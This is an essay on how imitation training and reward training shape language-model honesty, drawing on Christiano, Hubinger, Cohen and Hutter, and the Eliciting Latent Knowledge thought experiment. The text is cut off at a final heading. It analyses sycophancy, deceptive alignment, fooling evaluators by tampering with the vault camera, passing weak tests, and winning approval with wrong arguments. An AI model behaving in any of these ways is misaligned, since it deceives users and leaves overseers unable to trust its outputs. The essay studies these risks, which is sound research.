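# Training AI to imitate human answers or to earn reward for its own: hidden knowledge and the incentive to deceive

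## Two ways to train a model to answer questions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers can train one to answer questions in two basic ways. In imitation training, people write good answers and the developers adjust the model until it gives those answers high probability. In outcome-based training, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

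The choice matters most when the model has information that its trainers lack. Imitation trains a model to write what people would have written, including their mistakes. Scoring can train it to give better answers than that, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. But an answer that only looks right earns the same reward as one that is right if it fools the people scoring it.

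### Pretraining and imitation

Both methods start from a pretrained model. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about the world but only continues the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals. The model has learned that the answer is Paris, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions.

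Imitation training supplies the habit. Developers collect questions, pay people (the demonstrators) to write answers, and continue training on the pairs. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the expected log-probability of the human answer:

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is a question, y is the answer a demonstrator wrote, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to that answer, and E is the average over all question-answer pairs. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each update raises the probability of every token the demonstrator wrote, given the tokens before it. According to Lambert, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions.

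The formula has no term for truth. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies, so if seven in ten demonstrators would write a certain answer, the best imitator gives it a probability of 0.7. Many older machine learning systems work this way. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, though few researchers describe them as imitators.

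### Training on scores

In outcome-based training, developers supply questions without answers. The model writes one or more answers to each question, a scorer gives each answer a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. One score usually covers the whole answer, so the algorithm has no direct measure of how much each of several hundred tokens contributed to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) lists this credit assignment problem among the reasons the method is harder to run than imitation. Goldberg also stresses the method's advantage that low scores identify bad answers the model actually produced, whereas demonstrations only show it what to do.

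Asking a person to score every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict the person's judgement. This is a reward model. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number r such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

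This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It predicts that people will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that nearly everyone will choose the higher-scoring answer when the gap is large. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to people's actual choices.

The score alone makes a poor target, because a model that chases it without restraint may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood after imitation training. The objective, which training tries to make large, is then:

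J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average E is now taken over answers that the model π itself produces, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x. The reference model is π_ref. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to earn a higher score.

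The objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. Put both terms under one average, so that the model is maximising the mean of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the mean of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which is the same as the mean of log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The product in the denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), which depends on the question but not on π. What remains to be minimised is the KL divergence between π and that rescaled product. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best model is:

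π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In short, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls this an exponential tilt of the original model. Physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Real training only approximates it, since developers stop after a limited number of steps and no finite network can represent every distribution, but the formula is still the best guide to the direction in which training pushes the model.

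### An illustration with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that A is true but 80% of people believe B.

An ideal imitator of these demonstrators answers B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, as they do, and its average loss is about 0.50. Answering B 99.8% of the time would raise the loss to about 1.2, because the model would give A a probability of only 0.2% when 20% of the demonstrators wrote it.

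Now suppose we train the model on approval. B earns 0.8, the share of people who would approve of it, and A earns 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the formula puts the odds of B against A at exp((0.8 − 0.2)/0.1), which is e⁶, or about 403 to 1. The trained model answers B about 99.8% of the time, even though only 80% of people would approve of that answer.

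In the final case, a check of correctness replaces approval and gives 1 to A and 0 to B. The odds of A against B are then e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives the true answer, even though most people reject it. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that the optimum is unique for any finite set of answers with scores between 0 and 1, so these figures describe the only solution.

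| Training | Score of A | Score of B | Share of B, indifferent reference | Share of B, reference that already answers B 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | none | 80% | 80% |
| Approval, β = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Correctness check, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | about 0.02% |

The last column is closer to practice, where reward training normally follows imitation. The starting point hardly matters here because the scores differ by much more than β.

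So outcome-based training amplifies whichever answers score higher, whether they are true or popular errors. The strength of this effect depends on β. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to people who prefer B four times out of five would score B higher than the alternative by log 4, about 1.39. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal odds for B are exactly 4 to 1, the same as the imitator's. With β = 0.1, they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one.

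The formula also limits how far training can raise a rare answer, because it multiplies the probabilities the reference model already assigns. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, and a very rare one may stay rare. If the reference model gave A one time in a million, the correctness check at β = 0.1 would raise its probability only to about 2%. The contrast between the imitator and the approval-trained model also depends partly on how people use them, since a user who always takes the imitator's most probable answer gets B every time too.

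### Approval is one kind of score, correctness another

The two scores in the example measure different things, and arguments about reward training often go wrong by treating them as the same. In approval training, the score is an evaluator's judgement of the answer or a reward model's prediction of that judgement. In verified-outcome training, the score comes from a check of the answer. Lambert gives an example of each. A request to explain opportunity cost in economics has no single right answer, so a person or a model has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate and complete. The sum of the prime numbers below 20 is 77, and a few lines of code can compare the model's final number with that. For programs, the usual check is a set of tests that run the code on known inputs.

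A check only catches the errors it tests for. One of Lambert's examples asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that was right for those three inputs and wrong for all others would earn full reward. Somebody also has to supply the answer key, and in the illustration above, a key written by the 80% would have rewarded B. Still, flattery and persuasion cannot change a fixed answer key, and developers act as if they trust checks more. Lambert reports that many teams training models to reason through mathematics and code have dropped the KL penalty, partly because their scores were less prone to this kind of exploitation. In the formula, that means letting β shrink towards zero, where all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers that the reference model has any chance of producing.

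Scoring methods also differ in whether they score the result or the working. Outcome scoring checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer of 77 through two errors that cancel gets full marks. Step scoring labels each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, and some researchers propose it as a remedy for misleading answers. Both methods can rely on approval or on verification. Step labels, for example, can come from a person, who may misjudge a step, or from a proof checker that verifies every line.

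### Knowledge, honesty and deception

Asking a model a question is not enough to establish what it "knows", so the word needs a careful definition. A workable one is that a model knows that A if it contains information favouring A and that information affects some of what it does. For example, a model might answer B when asked directly but rely on A in a related calculation. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses but does not state when asked, and elicitation means getting the model to reveal it.

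A better score after training is weak evidence that the model had the knowledge beforehand. Lambert describes a case in which training seems to have elicited existing knowledge. The Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small OLMoE model with new post-training but mostly the same pretraining, and its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. But Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only where the later training is light. Companies now use so much computing for reward training that some of the ability may be new.

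An honest answer reports what the model knows and admits what it doesn't know. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a similar standard, that the model should not fabricate information or mislead the user. An honest answer can still be false if the model has bad information.

An answer is deceptive if it leaves the evaluator with a false belief and training reinforced it for doing so. The definition omits intention because it is hard to say whether a language model can intend anything, and the harm to a person who relies on the answer is the same either way. The SmartVault thought experiment, in which people can see a guarded diamond only through cameras, concerns answers of this kind.

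When a model gives the false answer B, then, at least three histories are possible.

- Falsehood by ignorance: the model has no information that favours A, and B is its best guess.
- Falsehood by copying: the model has the information, but the demonstrators wrote B and it learned to write what they write.
- Falsehood by reward: B is the answer that evaluators liked, and training strengthened it for that reason.

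Under the definition, a false answer is deceptive only if the model gives it because training rewarded it, but a user who sees only "B" cannot tell whether the cause was reward or ignorance. Retraining the model against a correctness check can help distinguish the two. If the model switches to A after a little training, and also corrects its answers to similar questions left out of that training, it probably had the information all along. If it corrects only the answers it was trained on, it more likely didn't know.

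Some cases fall between ignorance and copying. Goldberg, repeating an argument by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, observes that demonstrators write answers the model has no way of knowing. Training the model to reproduce them may teach it to confabulate, giving a confident answer whether or not it has one. One reader of his essay disputed this, citing a chart in the InstructGPT paper in which models trained only by imitation made things up less often than those that went on to reward training. Another replied that the chart pools models of different sizes.

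Sycophancy is a familiar example of a model learning to say false things because they earn reward. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert attributes this to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

### Both methods in one system

Hardly any developer uses only one method. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000. The team trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last stage, they trained the model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its answers. They claimed only that this process fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors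 and themselves.

Later recipes added training on questions with checkable answers. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on roughly a million examples for imitation, a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on checks for its R1 model of January 2025. It first trained the model to imitate a filtered set of worked reasoning, then ran a long stage of training on verified outcomes, returned to imitation on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with a mixture of checks and reward models. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist model for each kind of task, often around ten in total, and then teaching one final model to match them all.

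These recipes blur the boundary between the two methods. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came largely from its own model and were filtered for quality. That stage used the imitation loss, but the answers to copy were selected by score, so the selection works as outcome-based training does. Most of Tülu 3's demonstrations came from other language models, including GPT-4o, all of them trained with reward. A model that imitates such a teacher can copy a falsehood that the teacher learned to produce because it was rewarded.

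## Arguments about imitation: safety and its limits

Copying people looks like a safe way to build an AI system. Very few people cause catastrophes, so a faithful copy of an ordinary person shouldn't cause one. Most arguments about imitation concern how faithfully training can copy a person and how useful a faithful copy would be.

### The copycat argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the case for imitation in *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control. He describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. It won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This rules out most catastrophes for an easily understood reason, without anyone having to list the dangerous actions in advance.

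Christiano thinks the obvious objections are weaker than they look. A person is never in the machine's position, but can operate the machine by remote control, so that the demonstrations have the same format as the machine's own outputs. If a task is too hard for a person to control by hand, such as fine robotic movement, the person can let an AI system handle the basic motions and then demonstrate how to combine them. A copycat can also use any technique that helps it predict the user, including a planning algorithm if the user plans.

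For question answering, the copycat is the ideal imitator described earlier. If some demonstrators lie, it lies roughly as often as demonstrators do overall, but its training doesn't make a falsehood more likely just because an evaluator would like it.

### The robot that learns to fail

Christiano's objection to his own argument is that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually can't match a person exactly. His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way almost indistinguishable from the person's failures.

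On many natural definitions, the best imitation is for the robot to fail every time. One definition is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a given trial. That chance is zero if the robot stacks slowly, because the person never does, and 5% if its stack collapses. The KL divergence from the previous section, averaged over the robot's behaviour, is log(1/0.05), or about 3, for constant failure, but infinite if the robot even occasionally stacks slowly. The ordinary imitation loss also favours failure, because probability placed on behaviour missing from the demonstrations does not reduce it. Another definition uses a judge who watches one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was. The judge is always right if the robot stacks slowly, but right only 97.5% of the time if it always fails.

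This undoes the guarantee in two ways. The person's stacks sometimes collapse too, so the robot obeys the rule even though it fails twenty times as often. And a strict rule against doing anything the user wouldn't do forbids the behaviour everyone wants, a slow and successful stack, because the person never does that. Christiano concludes that when a system can't meet its objective, the result depends on how it happens to approximate that objective, and is no longer determined by the promise about the user's behaviour.

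The example shows that the safety argument needs an extra premise, that the imitator is good enough to match its demonstrator. It doesn't show that imitation leads to disaster, because the robot is useless rather than dangerous. Counting any standing stack as a match, however long it took, could repair this case. But then somebody has to decide which features of the behaviour matter, and much of the appeal of imitation was that nobody had to make that decision.

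A language model could face the same problem. Suppose experts usually answer a hard question with a short correct derivation and occasionally with a short wrong one. A model might be unable to do the short derivation but able to reach the answer by a long route that no expert would write. It may then get a lower loss by writing something short and wrong. This is closely related to Schulman's worry that imitation teaches confabulation.

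Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score even when the goal is to imitate. The developer can infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and train the system to achieve it, or have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, which is a form of approval training. He calls the fallback sensible and says it was the only response researchers really understood at the time, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation because maximisation has its own problems.

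One possible fix is for the human demonstrator to avoid behaviour that the AI cannot imitate. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI player cannot learn to. A classifier trained to tell the two apart may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI player trained to fool that classifier will keep trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. So the human looks at what the classifier has learned, stops collecting stars, and tries to score well without being recognisable as human. This works well when the star is the only difference, but Christiano expects it to be much harder when the human and the AI play in quite different ways.

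### How high is the ceiling?

A perfect imitator of people says what they would say, so it seems unable to do better than they do. This ceiling argument is the main reason to doubt that imitation can bring out knowledge that demonstrators lack. The ceiling depends on who the demonstrators are and what help they have.

An imitator trained on many demonstrators can outperform most of them. Suppose 70% of demonstrators answer each question correctly and the other 30% scatter over wrong answers. A model that samples from their distribution is right 70% of the time, but a user who always takes its most probable answer is right every time. The model can also draw on different people's expertise, copying a chemist on chemistry and a lawyer on law. But pooling answers cancels only the errors that people don't share, so a popular falsehood like B in the earlier example remains.

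Demonstrators could also spend longer on each answer. If they spent a month, the model would learn to predict the product of a month's work. But it would have to produce that answer with whatever computation it has, and if that isn't enough, it is in the same position as the robot.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a deeper obstacle. People given a long time to think also learn, and Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation can't copy this. He imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to predict the moves of another program while that program learns an Atari game from scratch. The other program improves by changing its own parameters over millions of steps. The transformer's parameters are fixed once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce all those changes in its temporary activations.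 Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a person as he is today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the process of learning in a way that would extend to someone spending years building a new field.

A reader objected that a model can reason through many more steps than one pass through the network allows by writing notes and reading them back, and that reward training could teach it to write notes it can use. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more text, and that a textbook doesn't help a reader who has to understand every concept in it afresh at each step. He proposed training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, giving it linear algebra textbooks, and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment. He instead offers evidence from released models, which have also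 had reward training, so it is weak evidence about pure imitation.

Imitation could produce much more capable models if the people being imitated had help from AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a method called imitative amplification, in which developers train a model to imitate a person who answers questions with that model's help. As the model improves, the person can give better answers, and developers repeatedly train the model to imitate those. If every round of imitation were perfect, the process would approach what Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", which is in effect a huge tree of people who answer questions by putting smaller questions to one another. If each person asked ten others, a tree five levels deep would contain 11,111 people, and the model would be imitating the whole organisation.

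Christiano argues on these grounds that imitation can go far beyond human ability, though he says how far is a big open question. The method requires people to break hard problems into easier ones. Hubinger points out that this won't be enough if some problems need a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sceptical. In a critique of Christiano's approach that the institute published, he wrote that he could see no concrete version in which all the parts worked at once, because answers to one difficulty he raised seemed to make others worse.

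Imitation does impose a ceiling, but it is set by whatever process produces the demonstrations, which need not be one unaided person. The argument also applies only to ideal imitators. Real ones sometimes give better answers than the flawed ones they learned from, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

None of this guarantees that a model's answers will reveal its latent knowledge. If a model learned a fact in pretraining that no person in the tree could work out, perfect imitation of the tree would leave that fact out of its answers. The model would be a human simulator, answering with what a person would believe on the available evidence.

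### Imitating the helped person, or pleasing them

In approval-based amplification, as in the imitative version, a person consults a model. But developers train the new model to give answers that this assisted person would approve of, rather than to write what the person would have written.

Christiano and the research organisation Ought moved from the imitative to the approval-based version. According to a participant's summary of their email discussion with Hubinger, Christiano's main concern was that the assisted person would become too capable for the model to copy. This is the block-stacking problem again, and imitating an amplified person was the main case that prompted Christiano's essay. When a student can't match its teacher, the distance between their answers is a poor guide for training, but the teacher can still tell which of the student's two attempts is better. William Saunders,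 who also took part, added that approval was easier to test with human subjects because the trees of questions needed to complete a task were more manageable. The participant who wrote the summary suggested that the teacher could set easier material whenever the student stopped learning, but said he had received no reply.

Hubinger still prefers imitation because we know how a perfect imitator would behave. It would act like the tree of people, whom the developers can choose and instruct. The hope, in Hubinger's words, is that "all the optimization power is coming from the humans". Approval training puts a model between each person and the next, trained to produce whatever the person above will approve of. He thinks it extremely likely that such models could game human approval, and nobody knows what a perfect approval-seeker would do. To try to make approval safe, people could write their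 own answer first and then rate how close the model came. Hubinger doubts this would help much, because the person still reads the model's answer before rating it and may be swayed by it.

Christiano replied that the weaknesses in human judgement need fixing either way. Searching through many options for the one that scores best is a good way to solve problems, and a competitive system has to be able to do it safely in use. The people in Hubinger's tree would want to search this way too. If they search for whichever argument looks most convincing, the tree has the same flaw as approval training. Hubinger could tell them not to, but every such restriction makes the tree less capable, and a tree limited to simple arithmetic would be safe but worthless. The choice between imitation and approval training seems to me to depend on whether the people in the tree can solve hard problems without searching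 for what persuades them. If they can't, imitation loses most of its advantage.

Relying on approval may be limited by the evaluator's knowledge, much as imitation is limited by the demonstrator's. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects Christiano's amplification methods but sees promise in a system that checks whether a person, as they are now, would approve of each plan, before it has had a chance to manipulate them. No one could review billions of plans, so the system would need a learned substitute for the person. That substitute can't judge a plan in a field of science the person has never heard of.

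Developers often compromise by training for reward while penalising any move away from an imitator, which is the β term in the earlier formula. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which spreads its probability over every explanation that fits the data. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Training can then make those actions likely if they earn enough reward. If the imitator gives a bizarre action a 1% chance, making it near-certain produces a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.46, well below a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

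### Could a pure imitator cause a catastrophe?

Two of the same researchers defend imitation with no added reward training. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. The article appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, but a manuscript was public by April 2024, when Grilo (2024) shared it on a discussion forum under the same title.

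They argue that an advanced imitator would not take control of humanity and then let everyone die, because that would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to detect. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. One objection is that nobody knows what people would do with such power, since no one has had it. This weakens the claim about taking control more than the claim about extinction, because even a tyrant would need people to rule.

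Most of the paper rebuts six arguments for the opposite conclusion, which Cohen and Hutter adapted from essays, posts and one longer paper. In several of them, some part of the imitator acquires goals and takes control of the rest.

Yudkowsky made two of these arguments. In 2008 he suggested that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions serve a goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter answer that whatever makes those decisions has only affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest account of its actions is that their effects end when the calculation does, so it would have no reason to act as if it could change the outside world. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that a plan is only an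 output. A subroutine may work out which emails would get a factory built, but the factory won't be built unless something sends them.

Two other arguments concern the explanation that a predictor might find for its data. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do X optimally" is a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler and more dangerous one. The reply is that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world, so the dangerous explanation fits the data badly. In 2016, Christiano argued that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and that those beings could insert well-timed errors to serve their own ends. He claimed only that this argument might be correct. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of some range of worlds, and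 that it is simpler to suppose the data came from that range directly, with no beings involved.

In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model imitating a human author would write what the author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, so its plan for doing so would work only in the story. This seems to me their most convincing argument.

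The sixth argument has had the most influence. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a trained system has its own goal, behaves well during training so that the goal won't be altered, and pursues it after deployment. Cohen and Hutter say that the original examples involve reward training and don't carry over to imitation. They also argue that such a system couldn't protect itself. Part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the hidden agent's only job during training would be to approve the result. Because the agent would add nothing to accuracy, each update would tend to weaken it or turn its parameters to something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on the design of the network.

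### What a low training loss leaves open

The best reply is that a learned imitator may not compute what its training loss describes. This reply doesn't need any of the six stories. Many models can predict people well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and training may find any of them. Hubinger supports imitative amplification, but has argued that a model which only appears to behave like a particular person is not safe to amplify, or perhaps even to train. He notes in his overview that the process reaches the ideal tree only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

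Cohen and Hutter address the version of this in which a hidden agent waits for a chance to act, but they say much less about ordinary error. Their positive argument assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well, and the block-stacking example shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Their later result gives the critics some support, since it concerns an imitator that assigns some probability to inhuman actions in unfamiliar situations. A pure imitator would rarely take such actions, but a system that acts millions of times, with each action leading it further from its training data, has many chances to go wrong.

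Defenders of imitation would have to show that a real imitator stays close to human behaviour over long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, including tasks it does worse than people. Critics would have to identify a mechanism by which imitation training creates and preserves a goal-directed part, or demonstrate that ordinary errors build up into competent and harmful behaviour. Showing that errors happen is not enough, because most are harmless. Neither side has made its case. I find Cohen and Hutter's argument persuasive against the claim that good imitation would likely lead to catastrophe, but less persuasive as a guarantee that the imitators people can actually build are safe.

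Their conclusion also covers few current systems. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained by reward to plan over the long term, which they consider an extinction risk, and they ask regulators to treat the two differently. Most deployed models have been trained by both imitation and reward. Where a model copied a reward-trained teacher rather than people, the premise that no human has ever behaved this way offers little reassurance. Byrnes similarly argues that further learning can change how an imitator behaves. In Byrnes's example, an agent that learned Pac-Man from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind once its training rewarded the score.

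## Arguments about approval: why a rewarded answer may not be an honest one

Approval training can teach a model to write better answers than its demonstrators could, but it also rewards wrong answers that people approve of. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around this weakness in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment.

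### A diamond behind a camera

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (moving parts that a computer controls), and the right combination of movements can stop even a sophisticated thief. The owner can see the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predicts what the camera would show next. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge how good each outcome is, and the developers train a reward model on those judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

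Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. That is part of their appeal, because the search may find a defence that no human guard would have thought of, and people only have to judge the result. But they judge it from the video. Suppose one sequence traps the thief and leaves the diamond on its pedestal, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a picture of that scene in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so they get the same score and the search may settle on either. If fooling a camera is easier than stopping a thief, most high-scoring sequences may fool the camera. Theorists have since named this deceptive inflation, and it can happen without anyone giving the system a goal of deceiving people.

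The owner could install more cameras and point some of them at the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. If the vault's security system is capable enough, it might find a way around every sensor, and the owner would be in an arms race with it.

They propose asking the system instead. The predictor could hardly have forecast that the camera would go on showing a diamond unless its calculations reflected the picture placed in front of the lens. The system therefore contains the fact the owner needs, as latent knowledge. The owner doesn't have to understand how the trick works, because a truthful "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough to reject the plan.

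### Two reporters with the same loss

To get answers, the developers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's network, where it can use the predictor's internal calculations. Nobody knows the right answers in the hard cases, so the developers train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when the cases get harder.

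To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human labeller both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with links showing which ones directly affect which others. If you know the values of some variables, you can use the net to calculate probabilities for the rest. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

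One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and works out which of the human's categories that location belongs to. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and calculates what a person would conclude after seeing them.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
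|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond safe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: obvious theft | no | no | no | no |
| Training: theft the labeller missed | no | yes | no | yes |
| In use: tampering nobody can see | no | none | no | yes |

Suppose the developers collect 10,000 labels and every one is correct. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so their loss is the same and nothing in the data favours the translator, which is the honest reporter. If the labellers missed ten thefts, however, the translator would disagree with those ten labels while the simulator still matched them all, and training would favour the simulator. Unpredictable slips in labelling would raise both reporters' loss equally, but any mistake that follows from what the labeller saw and believed raises only the translator's.

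The reporter in this story learns by imitation, since its loss measures how well its answers match human labels. A perfect imitator of the labellers is a human simulator, so replacing approval with imitation doesn't ensure honesty. Questioning a human simulator is also useless as a safeguard, because the search would again be rewarded for plans that fool people, and the reporter's answers would support those plans.

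### Better labels

The two reporters would give different answers if the training data included cases that fool an observer but have correct labels. A trusted person could produce such cases by operating the vault, trying to trick the people watching, and then labeling the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and wrongly reports that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong too.

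But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label the operator could produce and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. Giving people AI assistants would raise the standard again but not remove the problem, because learning to predict something may take much less computation than learning to explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could take far more computation to train, so the predictor may have knowledge that the assistants haven't yet passed on to people.

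Approval tolerates mistakes better than imitation does. Exact imitation penalises an honest answer for any difference from the labeller's, even an arbitrary one. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and assigning a loss of 1 only if the evaluator thinks the answer is clearly worse. Other models could point out ways the evaluator might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unjudged. Christiano and colleagues think this may achieve an error rate of one in a billion. Even with no errors, though, the two reporters would only do equally well.

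### Searching for an argument that will pass

In the SmartVault, the search is dangerous because it finds plans whose effects people misjudge. A search over written answers can also find ones that people misjudge, and an invented example shows how the amount of searching matters.

Suppose a model faces questions it can't solve. Evaluators approve of "I don't know" 30% of the time. The model can also write a wrong argument, and each draft has a 2% chance of being one the evaluator would accept. If it writes a single draft and submits it, it earns approval 2% of the time, so admitting ignorance pays far better. If it writes n independent drafts and can tell which ones the evaluator would accept, the chance of having at least one is:

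P(n) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 10% for 5 drafts and 29% for 17. At 18 drafts it reaches 30.5%, and a wrong argument becomes the better choice. With 100 drafts it is 87%. The increase comes entirely from more searching, since neither the model's knowledge of the questions nor the evaluator's gullibility has increased.

With a more careful evaluator, the model needs more drafts before a wrong argument is more likely to win approval than "I don't know", but enough drafts still get it there. If each draft had a 0.2% chance of passing instead of 2%, the model would need 179 drafts. If the chance stayed at 2% but evaluators approved of "I don't know" 60% of the time, it would need 46. The model also doesn't have to draft and choose deliberately, because approval training reinforces the kinds of wrong argument that pass, which raises the 2%.

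The example omits several things that could make deception less rewarding. A model that couldn't tell which drafts would pass would gain nothing from writing more of them, drafts that shared a flaw would tend to fail together, and there is no penalty for getting caught. But the example also understates the reward for deception by requiring the model to use one policy for every question. A model that submitted an acceptable draft when it had one, and otherwise admitted ignorance, would earn 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3, or 31.4%, with a single draft. That is more than the 30% it would earn by always admitting ignorance, so a model that can predict its evaluator perfectly would gain from some deception even with one draft.

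Measuring how often real people accept wrong arguments would require experiments with human subjects. A sound correctness check would reject all 18 drafts, however persuasive they were.

### Cotra's argument

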